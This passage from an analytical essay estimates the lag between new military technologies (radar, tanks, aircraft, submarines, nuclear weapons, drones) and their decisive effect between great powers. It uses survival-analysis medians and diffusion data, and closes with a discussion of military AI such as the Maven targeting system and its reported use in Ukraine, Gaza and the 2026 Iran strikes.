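| Radar | 1888 | 1935 | 1904 | 1939 | 1940 | 5 | 36 |
| Aircraft | 1903 | 1908 | 1903 | 1911 | 1940 | 32 | 37 |
| Precision strike | 1898 | by 1918 | 1940 | 1943 | none yet | over 108 | over 86 |
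| Drones | 1898 | 1916 | 1917 | 1944 | none yet | over 110 | over 109 |

Several of these dates are judgment calls. The submarine's principle date and first combat use both come from the *Turtle*'s attack in 1776. The decisive effect of nuclear weapons is taken to be the American thermonuclear threat to the Soviet Union in 1955. Dating it to Japan's surrender in 1945 instead would reduce the lag between the device and its decisive effect to zero. Electricity has no row because it produced too many devices to have a single lag.

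### Working out the median

The two unfinished cases slightly complicate the median, which is the middle value when the lags are ordered by length. Leaving them out would favour short lags and give a median of 25 years from the device date. Treating them as if they had ended in 2026 would be false.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. They usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which, as *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, lets each patient count for as long as the researchers know that the event has not happened. Here the event is a decisive effect. The method goes through the completed lags from shortest to longest, and at each one reduces the share of cases still waiting:

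new share = old share × (1 − d ⁄ n)

In this formula, n is the number of cases still waiting just before a given year, and d is the number that end that year. The share starts at 1.

| Lag from device | Technology | Cases waiting just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nuclear weapons | 7 | 1 × 6/7 = 86% |
| 17 | Submarine | 6 | 6/7 × 5/6 = 71% |
| 25 | Tank | 5 | 5/7 × 4/5 = 57% |
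| 36 | Radar | 4 | 4/7 × 3/4 = 43% |
| 37 | Aircraft | 3 | 3/7 × 2/3 = 29% |

*Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* (Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha, 2020) defines the median as the time by which the event has occurred in half of the cases. The share of technologies that have not yet had a decisive effect between great powers drops below half at 36 years, so that is the median lag. The share stays at 29 percent after year 37 because nobody knows whether or when precision strike and drones will have such an effect.

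With these figures the method gives the same answer as counting to the fourth of the seven lags, because both unfinished cases have already lasted longer than all the completed ones. The method matters more when an unfinished case has not yet lasted that long. If the count for drones starts with the armed Predator of 2001, their lag is known only to exceed 25 years. Drones then drop out after year 25, leaving three cases instead of four when the calculation reaches radar. The share of cases still unfinished falls there from 4/7 to 4/7 × 2/3, or 38 percent, and the median is still 36 years.

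Counting from programme dates gives a median of 29 years. The median also depends on how much a weapon must achieve before its effect counts as decisive:

- **Stricter:** the effect has to last, and the technology has to be its main cause. The submarine's date moves to 1945, by which time American submarines had cut off most of Japan's imports. Aircraft move to the carrier battles of 1942, and nuclear weapons to 1963, when neither side could escape unacceptable damage.
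- **Looser:** threats, wars against weaker opponents and large contributions to a victory all count. Tanks move to 1918, aircraft to the Munich crisis of 1938 and nuclear weapons to 1945. Precision strike ends in 1991 and drones in early 2025.

| Definition of decisive effect | Median from programme | Median from device |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 29 | 35 |
| As in the first table | 29 | 36 |
| Stricter | 34 | 39 |

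These medians are less stable than they look. The looser ones rely on the fear of bombing at Munich, which is doubtful evidence. Dating the effect of aircraft to the Marne in 1914 instead cuts the looser median from 35 years to 17 when measured from the device, and from 29 to 6 when measured from the programme.

### Durations that others have published

Hundley gives the durations for the atomic bomb, German tanks, carriers and the machine gun in his RAND study, and Krepinevich gives the other three in The National Interest.

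| Change | Years | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 4 | Development to use |
| Nuclear weapons, with missiles, doctrine and organisation | about 15 | Emergence to maturity |
| Tanks in the German army | almost 20 | First experiments in the early 1920s to blitzkrieg |
| Tanks, aircraft and radio between the wars | about 20 | First World War to Second |
| Carrier warfare in the US Navy | almost 30 | First experiments in 1910 to full development |
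| Machine gun in European war | about 40 | Completed technology in the 1870s to 1914 |
| Warships, from wood and sail to the dreadnought | about 50 | Mid-nineteenth century to 1906 |

Most of the twentieth-century estimates are shorter than the 36-year median, mainly because they count from a later date. Hundley counts the tank's lag from the German army's first experiments with it, several years after the British had used it on the Somme. Krepinevich's twenty years for the interwar changes leave out everything before 1918, including the first fifteen years of aircraft. Both men wanted to know how long armed forces took to exploit a technology already available to them, so the fairer comparison is with the 29-year median, which is measured from programme dates.

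Krepinevich's half century for warships measures how long the whole change took to finish, through a long series of inventions. France put steam engines and screw propellers on auxiliary ships in 1846 and began building seagoing ironclads in the late 1850s. Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, the first battleship with a main armament entirely of big guns, in 1906, sixty years after the French auxiliaries. But navies had already changed a great deal by 1860, and Krepinevich gives no date at which steam and iron first altered what Britain or France could do to the other.

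Older cases were slower still. According to Krepinevich, Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267, cannon appeared in Europe in significant numbers about sixty years later, and almost another century passed before cannon changed siege warfare in the 1420s. Hundley writes that the English developed the longbow over nearly a hundred years of wars within Britain before they used it against the French at Crécy in 1346. Precision strike and drones are evidence that lags have not shrunk steadily since then.

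Krepinevich also made a rough forecast in 1994, when he suggested that the revolution in precision weapons might be in its "early 1920s". France fell 18 years after 1922, so the equivalent date for precision weapons would be 2012. No great power had used guided weapons to defeat another by then, and none has since. This hardly refutes Krepinevich, who had allowed that the change might take several decades, but it shows that the comparison with the interwar years did little to help date the next case.

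### Too few cases, and three that ended together

Even if the seven cases were independent random draws from all military technologies of this kind, they would give only a rough idea of the median lag. Each would have an even chance of falling below the true median. The median would lie outside the range from the second-shortest lag to the second-longest only if at least six of the seven lags fell on the same side of it, which has a one-in-eight chance of happening. So there would be a seven-in-eight chance that the true median lay between 17 years and something over 86. Even this very wide range depends on the cases being random draws, which they are not.

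Adding the machine gun, at about 40 years, and the carrier, at 32 years (from the first take-off from a ship in 1910 to 1942), brings the number of cases to nine and leaves the median at 36 years. The extra cases help less than one might hope, because the carrier partly repeats the aeroplane case.

The cases are not independent either. *Survival Analysis Part I* notes that the Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the shares together on the assumption that events are independent. Tanks, radar and aircraft all reached their decisive effect within a few months of each other in 1940, because that was when Germany attacked in the west. Radar and aircraft even did so in the same battle, the Battle of Britain. If the same campaigns had taken place five years later with the same results, all three lags would have been five years longer and the median would have been 41.

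An earlier war might not have shortened the lags, though. Germany formed its first panzer divisions in 1935, and Chain Home was ready only in 1939. A war in 1930 would probably have come too soon for either, and the lags would have continued until a later war. Each lag therefore had two parts: the time until the technology was ready, and the time until political events led to a war that tested it. For the tank and radar, the wait between readiness and war was short.

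A cautious reader could count the three as one case. That would leave five cases, and the median would be the merged case's lag, which could be anywhere from 25 years (the tank's lag) to 37 (the aeroplane's).

### The weapons that never arrived

All the completed cases are successes, which is why people remember them. Hundley thinks there have probably been as many failed revolutions in military affairs as successful ones. His examples of failures include the nuclear-powered aircraft, the electromagnetic gun and high-energy lasers. Years of attempts with lasers had produced no useful weapon by 1999.

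If he is right, the median changes drastically. Suppose each of the five successes is matched by one failure, a weapon that never has a decisive effect. There are then twelve cases, and seven of them, or 58 percent, still have had no decisive effect after year 37. That share never falls to half, so there is no median. The lag of 36 years describes the weapons that succeeded, and we can't yet know whether a new technology will be one of them.

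Hundley's estimate is only a judgement, and he does not list the failures. He also uses the word "failure" loosely. His examples of "failed or incomplete" revolutions include British tanks and carriers, although other countries succeeded with both weapons. Counting failed weapons would give a different total from counting the armed forces that missed an opportunity.

It is also hard to tell a failure from a long delay. Hundley notes that airmen developed the idea of strategic bombing in the 1920s and 1930s, before aircraft and bombs were good enough to carry it out, and that the revolution came only with nuclear weapons, long-range bombers and missiles. An observer in 1943 could reasonably have listed the strategic bomber as a failure. Hundley thought the laser might still succeed, so by his account it was closer to a censored case, one whose outcome was not yet known.

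### Moving the start

The largest uncertainty in the median lag is the choice of starting date for radar. Radar's lag is 36 years counted from 1904, when Hülsmeyer demonstrated a ship detector in Cologne. Counting from the Daventry test of 1935 instead reduces radar's lag to 5 years and the median for all seven cases from 36 years to 25.

Hülsmeyer's detector qualifies as a first working example as much as the Wrights' aeroplane, which was also useless as a weapon. But if a first working example must do at least a little of what later proved decisive, which for radar was detecting aircraft, then 1935 is the better starting date.

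Most other substitutions matter less. Starting the submarine with the *Hunley* in 1864 raises its lag from 17 to 53 years but the median only from 36 to 37. Using principle dates raises the median further, to 52 years, which is radar's lag from Hertz's experiments. A historian can therefore make military change look slow by starting with the scientific discovery, or fast by starting with the first well-funded programme, without getting any date wrong.

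Given these choices, the lag from a working device to a decisive effect is better described as a range of 25 to 39 years than as a single figure. The range applies only to technologies that eventually succeeded, and it would cover precision strike and drones only if they soon had a decisive effect.

### Thirty-one weapons in every country

There is much more evidence on a related question, how quickly new weapons spread. Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on states and their conflicts, publishes a dataset of when every state adopted each of 31 arms technologies, from small arms to ballistic missiles. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) presents this current version. Hariri and Wingender (2025) describe how they built an earlier version, with 29 technologies, in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*.

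The dataset counts a technology as adopted in the first year that a country's military, or another branch of its government, used it. Prototypes and samples from manufacturers do not count. For each country and year, a technology gets a 0 if the country has not adopted it, a 1 if it is in use, and a 9 if the country has moved on to something better of the same kind. For example, France adopted effective breech-loading artillery in 1877, so the technology gets a 1 for France from 1877 to 1897. It gets a 9 from 1898, when the French army adopted a gun with a mechanism to absorb the recoil.

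The dataset does not record how many of each weapon a country had, because sources before the twentieth century rarely give numbers. Hariri and Wingender argue that this matters less than it seems, since armies like to standardise their weapons. Russia, for example, adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and had made two million of them within five years. Armed forces also tend to adopt new technology faster than civilians. The Royal Navy put copper on the hulls of its whole fleet between 1779 and 1786, but only 18 percent of the British merchant ships on Lloyd's register had it by 1816.

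Most weapons spread along an S-shaped curve. A few countries adopt a weapon early, most of the others follow once it has proved effective, and some hold out for a long time. Breech-loading rifles spread unusually fast. Prussia pioneered them, and only a few of its allies had copied it before the rifles proved effective against Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 only a few countries lacked them.

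Hariri and Wingender measure each country's delay from the first adoption anywhere. Germany adopted the gun with a recoil mechanism in 1904, six years after the first adoption in 1898. On average, the leading countries (western Europe, Russia and the United States) adopted new arms five to ten years after the first user.

They then looked for what speeds up adoption, using 1,064 country-technology pairs. When they controlled for wealth, material strength and democracy, countries that fought a war within ten years of a weapon's first appearance adopted it 2.8 years sooner, and countries with a neighbour that adopted it in those ten years did so 3.9 years sooner. Richer and materially stronger countries also tended to adopt sooner. Once they controlled for lasting differences between countries, only war and a neighbour's adoption still had a clear effect, of 2.5 and 3.2 years respectively.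 The leading powers have faced both more often than most countries, which may help explain why their delays are short.

None of this measures decisive effect. By May 1940 Britain, France and Germany all had tanks and modern fighters, so nobody could have predicted the winner from their adoption dates. Hariri and Wingender deliberately leave out doctrine and organisation, which accounted for much of the difference between the three armies. They also leave out naval weapons because some countries have no coast, radar because its main use is not lethal, and nuclear weapons because they limited the data to conventional arms. Of the seven technologies in the first table, the dataset directly follows only aircraft, tanks and armed drones. It also favours successes, because they included an improved version of an existing weapon only if it came into widespread use.

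Hariri and Wingender find a link between better arms and victory. In 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, countries that attacked with more advanced arms than their target won 89 percent of the time, counting a draw as half a win. Countries that attacked with less advanced arms won 50 percent. Hariri and Wingender leave open how much of this difference the weapons caused. Many of these wars were also between very unequal countries. Large differences in technology are much less common between great powers that copy each other within five to ten years.

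The dataset is most useful for showing how much of a lag adoption can explain. Britain first used the tank in 1916. If the tank had then spread among the great powers at their average pace, most of them would have had it between about 1921 and 1926, 14 to 19 years before the fall of France in 1940. By this rough estimate, adoption explains less than half of the tank's lag.

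## Why some lags were short and how long the leads lasted

Slow copying between the leading powers explains only part of the lags. The other likely causes are peace, missing technologies, cost, the need to reorganise, and the lack of a definite enemy or problem to work on. The table gives a rough judgement of each cause for the five technologies that have had a decisive effect. For radar, it uses the later starting date, the Daventry test of 1935.

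| | Lag | Years at war | Missing technology | Cost | Reorganisation | Enemy or problem in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 5 | last year | little | moderate | moderate, partly done by 1918 | German bombers |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | Korea only | hydrogen bomb, long-range bombers | very high | little for first use, much later | Soviet Union |
| Submarine | 17 | last 3 | little | low | moderate | unclear until 1915 |
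| Tank | 25 | first 3 and last | reliable engines and tracks, radios | moderate | much | trenches, then unclear |
| Aircraft | 37 | 1914–1918 and last | powerful engines | high | much | varied by country |

The length of the lag seems to have depended most on whether the supporting technologies already existed. Britain needed only five years to make radar decisive once engineers had suitable valves and cathode-ray tubes. The tank and the aeroplane had the longest lags, and both needed better engines first. But they also required the most reorganisation, and five cases are too few to show how many years each cause added.

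### War, money and a definite enemy

Countries develop weapons faster in wartime. Britain first used tanks on the Somme 19 months after it set up the Landship Committee. *Slowing Military Change* (Alach, 2008) compares two American fighters. The P-51 Mustang flew its first missions two years after British buyers approached the manufacturer in April 1940. The F-22 became operational in 2005, 24 years after its first requirements were set.

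Peacetime programmes could also be fast. By Alach's dates, the P-26 fighter took two years in the early 1930s, and in the 1950s the F-104 took four and the F-4 eight. He attributes the later slowdown to causes including rising costs, bureaucracy and scientific limits. War probably shortened lags more by giving armed forces a reason to try several approaches at once, and an opponent to use the results on, than by speeding up individual programmes.

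Cost is a poor predictor of the lags. Nuclear weapons were the most expensive of the five and had the second-shortest lag. Krepinevich, writing in The National Interest, calls the nuclear revolution comparatively cheap because the weapons offered so much destructive power for the money, whereas Horowitz stresses the enormous expense of acquiring them. Both are right, and the great powers could afford the expense. Cost had more influence on which other states could follow than on the length of the lag.

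Having a definite problem to solve helped the British a great deal with radar, because their planners knew which bombers to expect and roughly where they would come from. Having a definite enemy also helped the American and Japanese navies with carriers. Tanks fit this pattern less well, since the German army created its panzer divisions when it might have had to fight any of several neighbours.

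### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory (*The Diffusion of Military Power*, 2010) is meant to predict which states will adopt a military innovation and who will gain from it. It starts at the "demonstration point", when the first user's actions make the innovation's full potential reasonably clear to everyone else, as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. The theory is therefore more informative about leads than about lags. A lead is the time one power holds an advantage before its rivals copy or counter it.

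How an innovation spreads depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity is the cost of adopting the innovation, which depends mainly on the price of each unit and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. Organisational capital is an armed force's capacity to change its doctrine, education and training. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz judges this capacity by how broadly a force defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has been since a change of regime or defeat in a major war. He expects forces that have gone longer without either event to be more rigid.

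The two requirements give four combinations:

| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Many states adopt quickly, weaker ones gain, and the lead is short | Established forces struggle, newer ones can overtake them, and the lead is long |
| High cost | Rich states adopt and pull further ahead of the rest | Few states adopt, and the first to succeed keeps a long lead |

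Horowitz tested the theory on four cases. Carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation, nuclear weapons required a lot of money but little reorganisation, and battleships required a moderate amount of both. Suicide bombing by terrorist groups cost little but required large changes in how a group worked.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz writes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and that China was only starting to become competent after two decades of work. According to *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, most other states chose cheaper alternatives, such as submarines and anti-ship missiles. Cost explains these later cases better than it explains Japan before 1941, which kept up with the much richer United States.

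Horowitz did not include tanks, but his theory correctly predicts that Germany would take the lead in them. Germany had lost a war in 1918 and changed its regime in 1933, so by his measure its army was younger than those of Britain and France. The theory also implies that Germany's lead should have been long, because tanks required a great deal of reorganisation, but the Red Army caught up within about three years. The Red Army was also young by this measure, and it was fighting for its country's survival.

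The Yale Review of International Studies criticises Horowitz's theory for defining organisational capital too loosely. If the best evidence that an army could change is that it did, the explanation is circular. The journal also argues that Horowitz neglects how badly a state wants a weapon. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies.

### The dispute over 233 terrorist groups

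The statistical evidence for the theory comes from suicide bombing. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* compares terrorist groups that adopted the method with groups that did not. Well-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, and older religious groups were much less likely to do so than younger ones. Groups with ties to others already using the method were also more likely to adopt it. Al-Qaeda, for example, sent members to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two American embassies in 1998.

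In 2014, Gilli and Gilli re-examined the case in *The spread of military innovations* and found that it did not support the theory. Horowitz published a defence in January 2015, which Gilli and Gilli quote and answer in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*.

Horowitz used age to judge how inflexible a group was, whereas Gilli and Gilli preferred size, because the business research he cited often concerned large firms. Horowitz replied that his theory drew on more than that research and gave no reason to expect size to matter. Gilli and Gilli then pointed to a footnote in his article that suggested size might reduce adoption and that only the data were lacking.

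Horowitz's measure of age is a more serious problem. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 counts as 23 years old. Of the 233 groups, 41 adopted suicide bombing, and 18 of those 41 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their founders may have wanted to use the method from the start. Horowitz answered that the theory mainly predicts a difference between groups founded before and after 1981, around when the method appeared. He also ran new tests without groups that had ceased to exist before 1987. Gilli and Gilli object that later groups had also seen many more attacks to imitate, so the difference does not show that those groups were more flexible.

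They also object that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in adopting the method. They measured this interest by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that groups facing stronger armies needed the method more. When they included this measure, Horowitz's main variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that most attacks were on fixed targets, which have little to do with tanks, and that the vehicle data ended in 2001.

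Horowitz is right that the vehicles are a very indirect measure of how hard a target was to attack. But the problem with his measure of age remains even if Gilli and Gilli's alternative is wrong. They do not deny that organisation matters in general, and in other work they found that it limits the spread of drone warfare. Without the terrorist groups, Horowitz's theory rests mainly on three cases involving states, which is too few to test it statistically.

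### Waiting for promotion

The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that a new way of fighting succeeds in peacetime when respected senior officers create a career path for the younger officers who practise it. He attributes organisational delay to the time those younger officers need to rise high enough to command, which is about a generation. He also thinks intelligence about a particular enemy did little to start such innovations, so he would give the last column of the first table less weight than Krepinevich does.

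The American carrier force fits Rosen's timing. Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, became the first head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921 and protected its airmen's careers. From 1926 the law required carrier commanders to have aviation qualifications. John Towers learned to fly in 1911 and became an admiral 28 years later, in 1939. Marc Mitscher qualified as a pilot in 1916 and took command of the main Pacific carrier force in January 1944, also 28 years later.

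But the Navy did not have to wait for such men to reach the top. The law led some senior officers to learn to fly, including Ernest King at 48 and William Halsey at 52. The captains of all three American carriers at Midway were qualified pilots, but the two admirals above them, Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance, were not. Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the Japanese carriers at Pearl Harbor and Midway, was a torpedo specialist. Carrier warfare seems to have depended more on a generation of experienced captains and staff officers than on admirals who could fly.

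The history of tanks supports Rosen's argument less well. Guderian took close to a generation to rise from the German army's motor transport staff, which he joined in 1922, to command of a corps in France 18 years later. But the panzer divisions were only five years old in 1940, and officers rose quickly because the army had grown from about 100,000 men in 1933 to several million. Erwin Rommel, an infantryman, took over a panzer division in February 1940 and led one of the fastest advances of the campaign that May.

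A career path was also not enough. Britain had a separate tank corps throughout the interwar period, but few of the generals who controlled the best posts supported it. Percy Hobart, one of its leading officers, trained an armoured division in Egypt. His superiors removed him in 1939, and the army soon retired him.

### The Dreadnought

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906 and had it in service by December. Earlier battleships usually carried four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. The *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, which made its long-range fire much heavier. Its steam turbines let it reach 21 knots, about three knots faster than most older battleships. It cost only a little more than the British battleships built just before it.

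Other navies had the same idea. The American Congress had approved two battleships with a single size of heavy gun in March 1905, and Japan had designed one of its own. Britain's lead came mainly from building the first ship very quickly. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, believed other navies were about to build such ships anyway.

The *Dreadnought* made every existing battleship look out of date, including the many that gave Britain its superiority. Horowitz argues, as Strategic Studies Quarterly reports, that this break with older ships helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large old fleet to remake or abandon.

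Germany first had to redesign its ships and begin widening the Kiel Canal to fit them. It started building its first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, in July 1907 and commissioned it in October 1909, almost three years after the *Dreadnought* entered service. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German programme, regarded the years from 1906 to 1910 with alarm. By the end of 1910 Germany had five of the new ships and Britain had ten, counting battlecruisers, which were faster and less heavily armoured.

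Britain's technological lead in dreadnoughts lasted three or four years. Its lead in numbers lasted longer. In August 1914 it had 20 dreadnought battleships ready, against Germany's 13, an advantage that by then came from money and shipyards.

While Britain had the only dreadnoughts, it won no important concession from Germany. Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong, but the government never adopted the idea. When the two main fleets met at Jutland in 1916, both had been using dreadnoughts for years.

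### Have leads become shorter?

Krepinevich argues in The National Interest that leads have shortened since Napoleon's time because the major powers now recognise a rival's advantage quickly and can usually afford to match it. The table lists the approximate length of leads, including some he discusses.

| Innovation and first holder | Lead | Years | Gain during the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow tactics, England | 1346 to about 1450 | about 100 | large parts of France, most of them later lost |
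| Napoleon's army, France | to about 1813 | at least 10 | much of Europe |
| Seagoing ironclad, France | 1859–1860 | 1 | none |
| Dreadnought, Britain | 1906–1910 | 3–4 | none of importance |
| Armoured warfare, Germany | 1940–1943 | 2.5–3 | France and much of the western Soviet Union |
| Atomic bomb, United States | 1945–1949 | 4 | Japan's earlier surrender, little from the Soviet Union |
| Hydrogen bomb, United States | 1952–1955 | 3 | little |
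| Stealth aircraft, United States | 1983–2017 | 34 | much against Iraq, nothing clear against a peer |

The end dates for these leads use different standards. The atomic lead ends with the first Soviet test and the hydrogen lead with the first Soviet test of a two-stage bomb, although the United States remained far ahead in bombers and in the number of bombs. The armoured lead ends only when the Soviet Union was winning large battles with its own tanks. By that stricter standard, the nuclear lead would last until at least the mid-1950s.

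Krepinevich is right about the contrast with the Middle Ages. France did not fully exploit the new infantry methods until late in the fifteenth century, although by then it had countered English archers with artillery. In 1442 it spent more than twice as much on artillery as on traditional equipment. The trend since Napoleon is unclear, however. The shortest lead in the table is the ironclad's, about a year between the French and British launches, but it is also one of the earliest after Napoleon's fall.

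Stealth aircraft are the clearest exception. The American F-117 became operational in 1983, and China put its first stealth fighter, the J-20, into service in 2017. Krepinevich warned in 1994 that a serious competitor might appear soon, but the Soviet Union had collapsed and China was still relatively poor. Horowitz's theory explains this long lead better, because stealth is expensive, complex and almost purely military. Leads tend to be short when a rich rival feels threatened, and the United States had no such rival for much of that period.

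Krepinevich also argues that even short monopolies are "real and often decisive in war". Germany's defeat of France supports him, because the campaign took only six weeks and France had no time to copy anything. The Soviet Union lost far more men and tanks in 1941 than France did in 1940, but it had room to retreat and factories beyond German reach, so it survived long enough to learn.

The American atomic monopoly lasted longer than Germany's lead in armoured warfare but achieved less against a rival great power. The United States took ten years to build a nuclear force that could change the balance, and by then its monopoly had ended.

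Long lags also give other countries time to overtake the inventor, as Germany and Britain did with the American aeroplane and Germany did with the British tank. The Soviet T-34, which helped end Germany's lead, owed part of its design to an American tank of the 1920s. An early start helps even less without the industry to develop it. Russia pioneered electronic jamming in combat in 1904, but Ding and Dafoe note that its electrical industry was too weak to exploit electricity fully. Five technologies have had a decisive effect, and only nuclear weapons, and radar if the count starts in 1935, had that effect first for the country that built the first working device.

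## Military AI measured by the same dates

AI is harder to date than the tank or the atomic bomb because the name covers several technologies that appeared decades apart. The lag is already 70 years if counted from the first AI programs, but only four if counted from the chatbots of 2022. AI has not yet had a decisive effect on the balance between great powers, so it is a censored case, like precision strike and drones.

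### Five places to start

The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, the year American researchers first ran a program that proved theorems in logic. Dating AI from that year means defining it broadly, as every attempt to make computers do work that takes intelligence. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to produce a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a planning system for naval battles. Under this broad definition, AI was first used in war 35 years ago, when American planners used a scheduling program called DART to help move forces for the Gulf War of 1991.

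The start date for military AI could be even earlier. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) treats AI as the latest of many military algorithms. Its earlier examples include the firing tables of the American Civil War and Tizard's rule for steering fighters towards bombers. It also notes that the image-locking method some Ukrainian drones use against jamming has existed in more expensive systems since the 1970s.

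A second candidate is 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won a contest in recognising photographs. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal weights, and deep learning uses networks with many layers. The Toronto network failed on about 15 percent of the images, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Simple neural networks had existed since the 1950s, so 2012 is the year they became useful, much as 1935 was for radio detection of aircraft. There is also a case for 2011, when a Swiss laboratory's network beat human testers at recognising German traffic signs.

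In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply deep learning to video from drones. A lag counted from this date should be compared with those that historians would count from the start of a programme. The next possible starting date is November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. This date applies if the technology is the general-purpose language model, which can summarise a report, write code or answer questions without separate training for each task.

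The last candidate is a future system that could replace most expert work. For people who have such a system in mind, the lag has not begun, and the uneventful years since 1956 or 2012 are no evidence of how long it will be.

| | All AI | Deep learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | 1956 | 1958 | 2020 |
| Programme | 1983 | 2017 | 2024 |
| Device | 1956 | 2012 | 2022 |
| First combat use | 1991 | 2017 | by early 2026 |
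| Decisive effect | none yet | none yet | none yet |

### Maven, from drone video to targets

Google was Maven's first main contractor and left in 2018 after its employees protested. The software company Palantir took over and built a much larger platform, the Maven Smart System. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, marks possible targets, and suggests a weapon for each. The United States used it during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021 and to give Ukraine target coordinates in 2022.

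Buying Maven took longer than putting it to use. In October 2022 an official blamed Congress for holding up the system's transition (Demarest, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, 2022). In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with long-term funding, by the end of September. The contract ceiling rose from 480 million dollars in 2024 to 1.3 billion a year later, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. A Pentagon official told Harper that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Some of that growth has little to do with targeting, since Maven now also supports logistics and budgeting.

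One American corps reportedly used about 20 people with Maven to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 Iraq war. Intelligence had already sped up before Maven. Grossman and Goldman describe a system that the National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007, which cut the time for information to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

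The largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By then Maven included Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American forces had already used Claude in smaller operations, including the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

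After 38 days the count had reached 13,000. An American admiral said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, Maven could have produced 13,000 recommendations in 13 hours, so finding targets probably no longer limited the campaign. The supply of aircraft and munitions, and the time people needed to check each target, are more likely limits.

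The strikes did not produce a clear victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that almost nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. In July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The outcome is only modest evidence that AI is not decisive in war, because bombing alone has seldom forced a government to give in. But the war also cannot show that AI would be decisive against a much stronger opponent, since it did not defeat Iran.

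It is also hard to tell what AI contributed. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News reports blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said he did not know what role Claude had played. If the maker of a model cannot trace its part in one strike, historians will find it very hard to judge how much AI contributed to the result of a whole campaign.

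Hours before the war began, President Trump had barred government agencies from using Anthropic's models, with six months to remove them, after the company refused to lift restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official claimed in June that American forces had also used Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in the strikes. EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil* reports that the Pentagon has since stopped using Claude and signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. American forces seem to depend more on Maven than on any one model inside it.

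### Ukraine, Gaza, China and cyber operations

Ukraine is the only country that has used modern AI on a large scale in a war against a great power. It received target coordinates from Maven, and software steers some of its drones through the last part of their flight. In November 2026 the Polish defence minister gave Palantir's technology an important share of the credit for Ukraine's resistance, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026). He signed a contract of about $300 million for Maven that day, so he had a reason to praise it. Drones, artillery and Western aid also helped Ukraine, and nobody can yet say how much less territory it would have held without AI.

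In Gaza, Israel used software to suggest buildings and people as targets. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, and that roughly one in ten marks was wrong. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as aids for analysts. Hamas was far weaker than Israel, so the war provides no evidence of how such software would affect the balance between peers.

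China has built prototypes of military AI but has not fought a major war since 1979. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had taken a model released by the American company Meta and adapted it for intelligence work. In 2025 Norinco, a state arms maker, showed a self-driving military vehicle that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some Chinese strategists write about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would help to dominate an enemy's perceptions and psychology. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that neither China nor the United States had reorganised its forces around AI.

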